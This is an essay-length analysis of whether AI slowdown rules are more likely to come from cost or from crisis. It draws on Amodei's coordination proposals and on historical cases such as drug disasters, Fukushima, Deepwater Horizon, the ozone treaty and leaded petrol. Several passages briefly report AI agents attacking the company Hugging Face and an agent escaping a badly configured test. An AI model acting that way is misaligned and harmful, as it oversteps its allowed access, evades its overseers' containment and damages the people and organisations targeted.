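Anthropic had other reasons besides cost. It found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Still, the outcome is close to what the cost-driven model predicts, because Anthropic adopted the safeguards it could afford and made the expensive ones depend on what its competitors did.

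### Amodei asks for coordination

If a company loses too much by pausing alone, one answer is to make everyone slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each receive a payoff of 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 10. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5. Slowing down alone would leave a company 4 worse off than this, but a rule that made both slow down would leave each 3 better off.

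Many company employees seem to agree with this description. In a letter that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a coordinated slowdown, though not to begin one immediately. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as saying it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

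In his September essay, Amodei turns this reasoning into a three-step plan. The first step is for each company to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and the third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Amodei thinks the other two need coordination, and that some of it will need government support.

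Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is consistent with Anthropic's position in February that pausing alone could backfire, because he is describing companies slowing down together.

Coordination also carries a legal risk. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, US courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as one to restrict output. If they found that its sole purpose was to restrict output, the agreement would be automatically illegal, and a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. A government could remove this risk by exempting such agreements or by imposing the limits itself.

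The essay also contains evidence for the crisis-driven model. Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Neither lowered the cost of restraint. The attack seems to have helped persuade him that a slowdown was necessary, while cost explains why he asked for one that would also bind his competitors.

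In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that includes audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

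### Cheap measures that nobody adopts

Cost doesn't decide everything, because governments are often slow to adopt safety measures that are easy to follow. Fastening a seat belt takes a few seconds, but no US state required drivers to wear one until New York did in 1984, 25 years after Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt.

The July attack on Hugging Face may be a similar case. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that the sensible remedies are secure test environments, minimal access for agents, rapid reporting and full liability for negligent releases. It doubts that a global agreement on the speed of AI is needed to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured test. Before the attack, some of these precautions would have cost a large AI company very little.

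A defender of the cost-driven model could reply that cheap measures have hidden costs. Drivers resented being told to wear seat belts, and politicians worried about losing their votes. That may be true, but anyone can find a hidden cost after a rule has failed to pass. A fair test needs an estimate of the costs made before the outcome is known, and the people best placed to make one usually have an interest in the result.

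Companies have reason to exaggerate the cost of a rule they expect to lose from, and to play down the cost of one they expect to gain from. Amodei's critics suspect him of the latter. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

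Under Stigler's theory, a slowdown could benefit the companies asking for it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford the rules Amodei wants, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Anthropic can probably afford $200 million a year, but a similar requirement would put most start-ups out of business.

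The critics' suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Amodei's estimate is wrong. A better reason to doubt the estimate is that the companies have yet to test it. When TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* appeared in September, none of the companies supporting Amodei's proposal had named a model it would delay. An outside analysis, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, concludes that limits on computing power or research methods would shrink the United States' lead over China but probably not eliminate it, and that American AI companies would suffer financially. That is a greater loss than Amodei describes, though smaller than many opponents of a slowdown assume.

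Legislators act on what they believe a restriction would cost, so a restriction could fail because of an inflated estimate. If there were a working substitute, banks that had used it could publish what it cost them. Legislators would then no longer have to rely on forecasts from companies that sell agents, or from companies that hope to sell the substitute.

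## How often accidents have changed the rules

Histories of regulation include many accidents. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014) lists nineteenth-century mining and railway accidents that preceded safety laws, and later unsafe drugs, London's "killer fogs" and chemical plant explosions. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin 2007) calls the usual explanation the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event angers the public and elected officials respond with a law. The crisis-driven model is a version of this narrative. But starting from laws and looking back for accidents misses the disasters that changed nothing.

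### The missing disasters

Suppose records of an industry cover 1,000 country-years. A serious accident happened in 100 of them, and a new law followed in 10. In the 900 years without an accident, legislatures passed 2 laws. A historian who starts from the 12 laws will find an accident behind 83 per cent of them, while one who starts from the 100 accidents will find that 90 led to no law. Both figures are correct, but neither measures the effect of an accident. Measuring it requires comparing the chance of a law after an accident, 10 per cent, with the chance in a year without one, about 0.2 per cent. In this example accidents make a law 45 times as likely, even though most accidents don't lead to one.

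Accidents can also come before laws by coincidence. If an industry has one serious accident a year on average, at random times, the chance of at least one in the two years before any given date is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent. Most laws would then follow a recent accident even if accidents had no effect on legislators' decisions. Supporters of a bill would still mention the latest accident in their speeches, which could lead historians to conclude that it caused the law.

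Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this problem in *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding essay of a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. They chose cases in which rules typically did change, because they wanted to know how crises change rules, not whether they do. As counterexamples, they note that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have led to significant regulatory change, and that the United States created its Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a crisis beforehand. That programme fits the cost-driven model better, because it made cutting emissions cheaper by letting power companies trade permits to pollute.

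### Gun laws after mass shootings

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by listing the events first and then checking what legislatures did. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) takes this approach to 169 mass shootings in the United States between 1989 and 2014. It counts shootings in which at least four people died, excluding gang crime and most family killings. Using 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states, it compares states that had just had a shooting with other states over the same period, so that a national trend would not be mistaken for an effect of the shooting.

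A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in a state by about 15 per cent the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. These shootings caused only 0.13 per cent of gun deaths. The researchers roughly estimate that it would take 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. This is strong evidence that legislators respond far more to sudden, prominent events than to steady harm.

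In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of enacted laws loosening gun controls more than doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened controls, whichever party was in charge. One reason may be that supporters of gun rights were better organised and more likely to write letters and donate money. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings occurred, so it is not clear that local voters wanted looser laws.

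The finding that shootings did not lead to stricter laws is less certain than the finding that they led to looser ones. Two people read a summary of each law and judged which way it went, but they agreed only 52 per cent of the time, and the researchers could use just 37 per cent of the laws to measure direction. Their method also cannot detect a nationwide response. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to more tightening laws under both parties, although that finding rests on only 11 cases. In a later case that fits this finding, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. Within a month, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The next year it let more teachers carry guns.

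A crisis can make legislators much busier without making them stricter. After an attack by AI agents, some legislators will want to limit agents, and others will say only better agents can stop bad ones and that limits would weaken the country's defences. Which side wins may depend on who is in power and who has prepared. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected advocates of gun control to do better in future because they would have specific policies ready.

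### What happened after 1,060 AI incidents

There have been few AI disasters but many smaller incidents. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,060 incidents added before December 2024 to a public list that volunteers maintain. The researchers used a language model to identify which of ten kinds of response followed each incident, based on reports about it. The party responsible made a public statement in 51 per cent of cases, and somebody investigated in 34 per cent. A law or policy changed in 79 cases, or 7.45 per cent.

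This figure does not mean that 7.45 per cent of AI incidents led to a law, because the researchers also counted companies' own policies. South Korea's ban on possessing sexually exploitative deepfakes counts, but so does TikTok's decision to publish its privacy policy in Dutch after users complained. Governments and regulators led the change in 54 cases, which is 5.1 per cent of the incidents, and AI companies contributed to 29. (Some cases involved both.)

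Even 5 per cent is hard to interpret. Many of the incidents were minor, such as a photo filter that reinforced racist standards of beauty, and one law for every twenty incidents like that would be a very high rate. Incidents from late 2024 had also had little time to produce a law. The study doesn't include periods or industries without incidents, so it gives something like the 10 in 100 from the invented example but not the 2 in 900 needed for comparison.

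The model's coding adds more uncertainty. Its judgements about responses matched the researchers' own about 87 per cent of the time. A few mistakes can greatly distort the count of a rare response. If the model wrongly recorded a change in law or policy after 2 per cent of the incidents that had led to none, about 20 of the 79 recorded changes would be false.

The study's figures on penalties may be a better guide to how governments behave. Regulators and other government bodies imposed penalties in 101 cases, nearly twice the number in which they led a change in law or policy. They mostly used existing laws on subjects such as privacy. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, a strict limit that did not require a vote in Congress. If a regulator already has the power to act, an incident can quickly lead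 to a restriction on one company without a change in the law.

### Why self-driving companies paused

Among technologies with a long public record of accidents, self-driving cars are the most similar to AI agents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 incidents between 2014 and 2025. They tested whether 17 events affected the level of reported incidents by comparing the six months before each event with the six months after. The events were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches or expansions of services. Because one test in 17 could easily look significant by chance, they adjusted the results accordingly.

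None of the 17 events had a statistically significant effect. Reports fell after four of the nine events that the researchers expected to increase them, and rose after four of the eight expected to reduce them.

Abraham and colleagues measured incident reports, not laws, so their finding does not show that crashes failed to change the rules. It is also a weak test of safety, because more than half the months had no incidents and none had more than four, so only a very large effect would have stood out. The reports also depend on what journalists cover. When the robotaxi company Cruise paused its operations in October 2023, after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, news reports of incidents increased while the collisions in California's official records fell almost to zero.

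The researchers' explanation for the null results is more useful than the results. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber suspended testing within nine days. The six months after the crash therefore include both the alarm and the quiet that followed, and their effects partly cancel out. This supports the view Hubinger and Shah put to Soares that companies will be the first to respond to a warning shot.

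A quick pause may make a law less likely, because by the time a legislature meets, the cars are off the road and the company has promised to improve them. The pause is voluntary unless a regulator can enforce it. In Cruise's case, a regulator could, because California requires permits for driverless cars. The state had suspended Cruise's permits two days before the company stopped its cars nationwide.

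Abraham and colleagues think the companies could respond so quickly because only a few of them ran self-driving cars, with fleets that regulators could identify. They contrast this with deepfakes, whose makers are often anonymous and use free software that people have copied thousands of times. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, reports of deepfake incidents rose in 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. AI agents could resemble either case, because a company can pause an agent that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one built on a model that anyone can download.

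### Two drug disasters and the bills that were waiting

A single case can show what an accident contributed to a law, but not how often accidents lead to laws. In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children in the United States died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The manufacturer had dissolved a useful drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing whether the mixture was safe. It did not have to test the mixture, because companies could sell a new drug without government approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one had none, which made the label wrong. The following June, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

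The bill predated the crisis by several years, so it fits the crisis-driven model less well than it first appears to. FDA's *Part II* explains that the agency saw Roosevelt's election in 1932 as a chance to ask for a new law. It wanted to inspect factories, ban false claims about what drugs could cure, and regulate cosmetics and medical devices. Congress held hearings on successive versions in 1933, 1934 and 1935. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle between interest groups.

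The deaths ended the deadlock and led Congress to add a requirement to the bill. Companies would now have to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it, which is approval before release on the ladder of rules. The requirement was a mild version of this, because a company could start selling after 60 days if the FDA did not object. It also cost little compared with the harm it could prevent, since a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was dangerous. Both explanations fit this case, because the deaths account for the timing and the low cost helps explain why Congress was willing to go that far.

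The thalidomide disaster had a similar effect in 1962. Thousands of babies in Europe and Australia were born with severe deformities because their mothers had taken the sedative during pregnancy. Hooper and Henderson acknowledge in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (2024) that the United States escaped most of the harm because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, never approved the drug. Congress tightened the law anyway. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices. His bill was in trouble when newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, but it became law that October.

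The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it wasn't safe, and the 1938 law already covered safety. Hooper and Henderson conclude that the new law would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster, and that it has caused deaths ever since by discouraging companies from developing useful drugs. Their first conclusion goes too far, because the law also gave the FDA more control over drug trials, and more than a thousand American doctors had handed out thalidomide samples in a so-called trial. But they are right that much of the law was a response to a different problem.

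Kefauver had also wanted to make companies license their patents to competitors after three years, which would have threatened their profits much more directly. After thalidomide, Congress passed the parts of his bill that companies could afford but dropped the licensing requirement, the most expensive part, as the combined model predicts.

Neither explanation predicts very well what happened next. Attention faded, and the cost of testing a new drug grew enormously, but the approval requirement has lasted more than sixty years. One reason may be that patients rarely find out about a drug that nobody developed, so few complain. Another is that agencies defend their powers. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, describes how the agency's officials used opportunities to expand their influence.

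### Germany after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000 people in Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear power plant. Tens of thousands of people had to leave the surrounding area (Balleisen et al., 2017, *Introduction*). Within days, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down. That summer its parliament voted to close the rest by 2022.

Germany also had a law to phase out nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. In 2002, a government of Social Democrats and Greens banned new reactors and limited how much electricity each existing one could still produce, so that a typical reactor would close after about 32 years. Angela Merkel's government later extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, but that extension had been in force for only three months when the tsunami struck. Fukushima led Germany to return roughly to the timetable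 that its power companies had planned around for most of the previous decade. Without the accident, some reactors might have run into the 2030s, so its effect was still large, but much smaller than if Germany had had no earlier plan to abandon nuclear power.

Cost explains some of what other countries did. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power and kept its reactors. Italians voted against a plan to build new ones, which was easy because Italy had none running. But Germany adopted a phase-out and the United States did not, though nuclear power supplied about 22 per cent of Germany's electricity and about 20 per cent of America's. That difference probably had more to do with politics. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that won control of a state government for the first time two weeks after the disaster.

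The phase-out was also expensive. German households already paid some of the highest electricity prices in Europe, power stations burned more coal and gas than they would have with the reactors running, and the government eventually agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. Giving up nuclear power became much more expensive in 2022, when Russia cut off most of its gas. The cost-driven model predicts a long delay or a repeal in that situation, but Germany kept its last three reactors open for only three and a half extra months and closed them in April 2023.

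This is the best single case for the crisis-driven model. A distant accident changed a rich country's policy at considerable cost, and the policy survived when the cost rose. The case doesn't quite refute the combined model, because Germany had substitutes, though many were dirty or expensive. Japan, where the accident happened, took all its reactors offline within about a year but later let some restart under stricter rules.

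### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, a blowout on BP's Deepwater Horizon drilling platform killed eleven workers. Nearly five million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico over three months. The disaster was sudden, visible and close to home, and Americans had a company to blame. The government stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf in May, then lifted the ban in October. It also split up the agency responsible for offshore drilling, which had collected money from the industry while policing its safety. In July, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have tightened the rules and removed the limit on what companies had to pay for spills, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012, Congress passed a law that sent most of the fines to the affected states but placed no new restrictions on companies.

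The size of the disaster cannot explain this. In 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about a twentieth as much oil in Alaska, and Congress responded the next year with the Oil Pollution Act, which required tankers to have double hulls. Legislators had been debating oil spill bills for more than a decade, and the industry had until 2015 to replace the last of its single-hulled ships. In 2010, by contrast, the plans under discussion would have loosened restrictions. Three weeks before the blowout, President Obama had proposed opening more of the coast to drilling. Gulf states depended on the industry for jobs, so people wanted drilling to resume even in some places the oil had damaged.

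| Disaster | What was already waiting | Cost of the main restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | A drug bill, under debate since 1933 | Low: safety evidence and a 60-day wait | Approval before release |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Kefauver's bill | Moderate at first, higher later | Stricter approval, without the patent rules |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Bills stalled for over a decade | Moderate, spread over 25 years | Double hulls |
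| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | A plan for more drilling | High for Gulf states | A temporary ban and a reorganised agency |
| Fukushima, 2011 (Germany) | The 2002 phase-out law | High, spread over 11 years | A permanent ban |
| Fukushima, 2011 (France) | No phase-out law | Very high | Reactors stayed open |

### What separates the cases

*Policy Shock*, edited by Balleisen and colleagues, covers responses to crises that range from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards. In his 2014 presentation of the project, Balleisen suggested that significant change is more likely if the government has already invested in reforms that opponents have blocked, and if the harm is severe, with obvious villains and victims. People must also see the crisis as relevant to them, which may depend more on similar technology or institutions than on distance, and somebody has to tell a convincing story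 about it. Several crises in a row increase the pressure to act and give officials a chance to improve their proposals.

Deepwater Horizon caused severe harm, had a villain and victims, and happened in American waters, yet Balleisen himself asked whether it had brought only "limited/cosmetic change". Unlike all the other successful cases, it had no blocked reform that was close to passing. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, and it means that a disaster's size is a poor predictor of the law that will follow.

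Balleisen's list omits the cost of the rule, but the cases suggest that it should be included. Legislators who acted after a disaster usually chose a rule that was cheap at first or gave companies many years to comply. Germany is the main exception on price, but even there the closures took more than a decade. The same may be true of rules for AI agents. A law that required companies to put a person in charge of every large bank transfer by next month would meet far more resistance than one that gave them five years, although agents could do a lot of damage in that time.

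Five disasters can't establish any of this, partly because all five are famous. Balleisen also warns that new rules often take a decade or more, because officials have to work out what went wrong and then design a response. The US government issued stricter rules for controlling offshore wells in 2016, six years after Deepwater Horizon, and loosened them in 2019. A researcher who looked only at the first two years after the accident would have missed both changes. But if a serious accident happened every year, almost every law would follow one within ten years by chance, so researchers who use a longer window need more evidence that the accident caused the law.

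## Whether substitutes came before or after bans on hazardous products

After most of the disasters in the last section, legislators chose rules that companies could afford, at least at first. A rule may be affordable because a substitute for the restricted product already exists, but companies may also develop a substitute because a rule forces them to. The histories of CFCs, leaded petrol and asbestos show both, sometimes within the same case.

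### The ozone treaty, step by step

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use as refrigerator coolants around 1930 because earlier coolants could poison people or catch fire. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans and insulating foam and used them to clean electronics. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

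The chemical company DuPont had more than half of US capacity to make CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, the company warned that industries connected to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans.

Consumers began cutting their demand for aerosol sprays before the government banned CFCs, and within a few years they had cut it by more than half. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its cans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in nonessential sprays in 1978. The ban cost little because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants worked about as well. There had been no disaster, so the ban counts against the crisis-driven model. It counts less against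 the combined model, because newspapers had covered the threat heavily and the public was alarmed.

Refrigerators and air conditioners had no such cheap alternative. In 1980, EPA proposed to limit the remaining uses of CFCs, and producers and users formed a lobbying group to oppose it. The proposal stalled as Ronald Reagan, who opposed new regulation, became president and scientists lowered their estimates of future ozone loss from as much as 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but some were toxic and the rest were expensive. The company stopped funding the research, and Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

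In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Nobody had predicted such a large loss. The "hole" had no known victims, but it suggested that something much worse could happen. Maxwell and Briscoe think it broke the political stalemate, even though scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused it.

The following year, two DuPont scientists calculated that the growing production of CFCs would significantly reduce ozone. In September 1986, the company supported international limits, and the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998. The United States had wanted a cut of 95 per cent and the European Community a freeze. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that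 did not join.

In early March 1988, DuPont still did not plan to give up CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a panel set up by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

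Governments then tightened the treaty. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date forward. The Cry Wolf Project quotes DuPont's testimony from January 1990 that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". By 1991, DuPont executives were urging the EPA to go faster. President George H. W. Bush set an American deadline of the end of 1995, six months before the date DuPont had warned about, and the country met it without severe disruption.

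The ozone treaty kept getting stricter for years, whereas under the crisis-driven model, rules should weaken as attention fades. The treaty also went much further than the conventions that followed Chernobyl.

### A treaty worth 170 times its cost

In Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the law professor Cass Sunstein argues that the United States supported the treaty because it was an extraordinary bargain for Americans. He relies on EPA's estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars:

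| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| The US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefits came from preventing about five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Even if the United States had acted alone, its benefits would have been 65 times its costs, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma over ozone. Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on climate change. Prominent studies suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States more than the country would gain, and it refused to join.

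Sunstein's figures suggest that the price of substitutes hardly mattered, although people often cite them in support of the cost-driven model. Under the decision rule described earlier, the treaty would have been worth joining even if it had cost 100 times as much, or if officials had valued the benefits only a hundredth as much as EPA did. With benefits so far above costs, cheaper substitutes could not have changed the decision. New evidence of harm, most strikingly the ozone hole, seems a more likely explanation for the timing.

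However, governments rarely add up costs and benefits so neatly. Most of the people the treaty would save had not yet been born, and the companies that would pay for it were already lobbying. EPA's total also depended on giving harm in the distant future nearly as much weight as harm today. In a reply to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and suggested that governments have other motives too.

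Sunstein has evidence that the analysis influenced officials. The Reagan administration was divided over how strict a treaty to seek, and a senior participant recalled that a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers was a major breakthrough. It found that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, even using the industry's estimate of that cost. Chance may also have helped, since Reagan, who unexpectedly overruled the treaty's opponents in his administration, had twice had skin cancer removed.

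The low cost of controlling CFCs probably mattered mainly because it weakened the opposition. Sunstein notes that officials took the lack of serious resistance from industry as a sign that controls would be affordable. If DuPont had campaigned against the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the same benefits might not have been enough to secure it.

### Why DuPont wanted limits on its own product

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's position to its commercial interests. After the aerosol ban, American producers had more factories than they needed, and the price of CFCs did not rise in real terms for over a decade. European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays, and the American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. By 1986, DuPont's main CFCs made little profit.

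The substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. Only a few large companies had the skill and money to make them, so competition would be weaker. But customers would not pay the higher price while they could still buy CFCs. A limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, and an international limit would stop foreign competitors from undercutting DuPont with CFCs. DuPont faced the same calculation as the imaginary AI company in an earlier section, which stood to gain $90 million a year from a limit on agents.

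A substitute may cost many times as much as the chemical it replaces and still add little to the price of the finished product. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs. If the replacement costs eight times as much, the price of the refrigerator rises by $14, or less than 3 per cent. The buyer may not notice the difference, but a chemical company that sells coolant for millions of refrigerators will. Manufacturers worried more about having to scrap equipment they already owned, so they wanted time to make the change.

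DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or found ways to avoid cleaning them. Congress taxed the extra profits from selling scarce CFCs and limited one group of substitutes, HCFCs, because they also damaged ozone, although much less. Another group, HFCs, did not damage ozone but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too. A company that develops a substitute therefore risks having regulators restrict that product next.

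DuPont's officials gave a different explanation, telling Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week they decided to stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that this was the full explanation, because the company had begun moving towards substitutes two years earlier. They conclude that political pressure, science and economic incentives were all necessary for the treaty. That seems plausible, though a single case can't show what would have happened without one of the three.

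Some European rivals suspected that DuPont had secretly developed a substitute and wanted a treaty to force everyone to buy it. Sunstein also writes that the industry's shift in 1986 apparently resulted from progress on substitutes. If so, the technology came before the treaty.

### What happened to patents after 1987

The economist Eugenie Dugoua tested this theory in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). She listed 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, then searched 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name each chemical goes by. Before 1987, few patents and articles mentioned these chemicals, and the number was hardly growing. After 1987, it rose steeply.

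To check whether chemists were simply patenting more of everything by then, Dugoua compared the substitutes with 28 hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals with similar kinds of uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty. Before the treaty, each substitute appeared in an average of 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, each appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison, an increase of almost 400 per cent. Mentions in scientific articles rose by 576 per cent.

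These figures include some work more than once, because many patents mention several of the substitutes. In a second test, Dugoua treated all 14 chemicals as one and compared them with a weighted mixture of pollutants whose earlier record had matched theirs. The increases were smaller but still large, at about 135 per cent for patents and 177 per cent for articles, and these figures are probably safer to use.

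Patents on substitutes climbed gradually after the treaty was signed, and the difference from the comparison group became statistically significant only in 1989. This timing also counts against a secret breakthrough. If DuPont had been hiding a finished substitute, it would have hurried to patent it before a competitor could, and patents would have jumped and then fallen back. Dugoua also found a similar increase for substitutes not used in consumer products, so pressure from shoppers is unlikely to explain the rise.

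Dugoua is less able to separate the treaty's effect from that of the science. NASA's panel reported only six months after the Montreal meeting, and DuPont announced its phase-out the same month. Both could have persuaded chemical companies to start work on substitutes, and the comparison group can't correct for this because news about ozone gave nobody a reason to study the other pollutants. Her estimates also include the effects of the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992. The estimates are good evidence that research followed the decision to restrict CFCs, but weaker evidence that the 1987 treaty caused all of the increase.

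Dugoua doesn't dispute that chemists had known of the main substitutes since the 1930s, or that one was already in large-scale production. But companies lacked an affordable way to make the others, proof that they were safe, and equipment that could use them. None of that was worth paying for in 1981, when there was little sign of new regulation.

She reconciles the two sides by treating the treaty as the first of several steps, in which a low-cost first restriction lowers the cost of the next. Companies could make the early cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs and wasting less, but the later ones would be much harder. If the first half of the cuts costs 3, the second half costs 20, and governments will accept a cost of up to 5 for each, they agree only to the first half. Companies then expect CFCs to become scarce and invest in substitutes, so the cost of the second half falls to 4 and governments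 can agree to that as well.

### How lead left American petrol

The worst accident in the history of leaded petrol did little to restrict its use. In October 1924, five workers died of poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making tetraethyl lead, a new petrol additive. Newspapers covered the deaths closely, New York City and a few other places banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales the next spring. A government committee then found no good reason to prohibit leaded petrol, and sales resumed in 1926. Lead was the cheapest way to raise petrol's octane rating, a measure of how well fuel resists igniting too early, and it stayed in American petrol for another seventy years.

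The restrictions that finally removed lead from petrol began as a way to control other pollutants. In the 1970s, carmakers started fitting catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes, to meet new limits on air pollution. Lead ruins these converters, so from July 1974 EPA required all but the smallest petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol, and new cars with converters had to use it. Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, attribute a large part of the fall in lead to drivers gradually replacing their old cars.

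EPA also planned to limit the lead that refineries could add to gasoline, but postponed the limits from 1975 to 1979. By the early 1980s, researchers had linked lead in the air to lower IQ in children and high blood pressure in adults. The Reagan administration had promised to relax regulations, but it tightened the limits on lead even though there had still been no disaster for the public to respond to.

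One reason was that some refineries had already paid for equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead. According to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the policy, they realised they would gain more from holding their competitors to the same standard than from deregulation. From 1982 to 1987, EPA also let refineries trade the right to use lead, so small ones that couldn't afford new equipment could buy rights from those that no longer needed them. Newell and Rogers estimate in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* that this flexibility saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

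The other reason was EPA's 1985 cost-benefit study, which estimated that a much stricter limit would cost refineries about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits worth roughly three times as much. Counting the effect on adults' blood pressure would raise the benefits to more than ten times the cost. EPA cut the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.5 in 1985 and to 0.1 in 1986. A complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996, when few drivers still used leaded petrol.

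Kerr and Newell examined how 378 refineries responded, using records from 1971 to 1995. They looked at isomerisation, a process that raises octane without lead. It was a good choice because refineries had almost no other reason to install it. The process had been available since the early 1970s, but a refinery that could use lead freely had little need for it.

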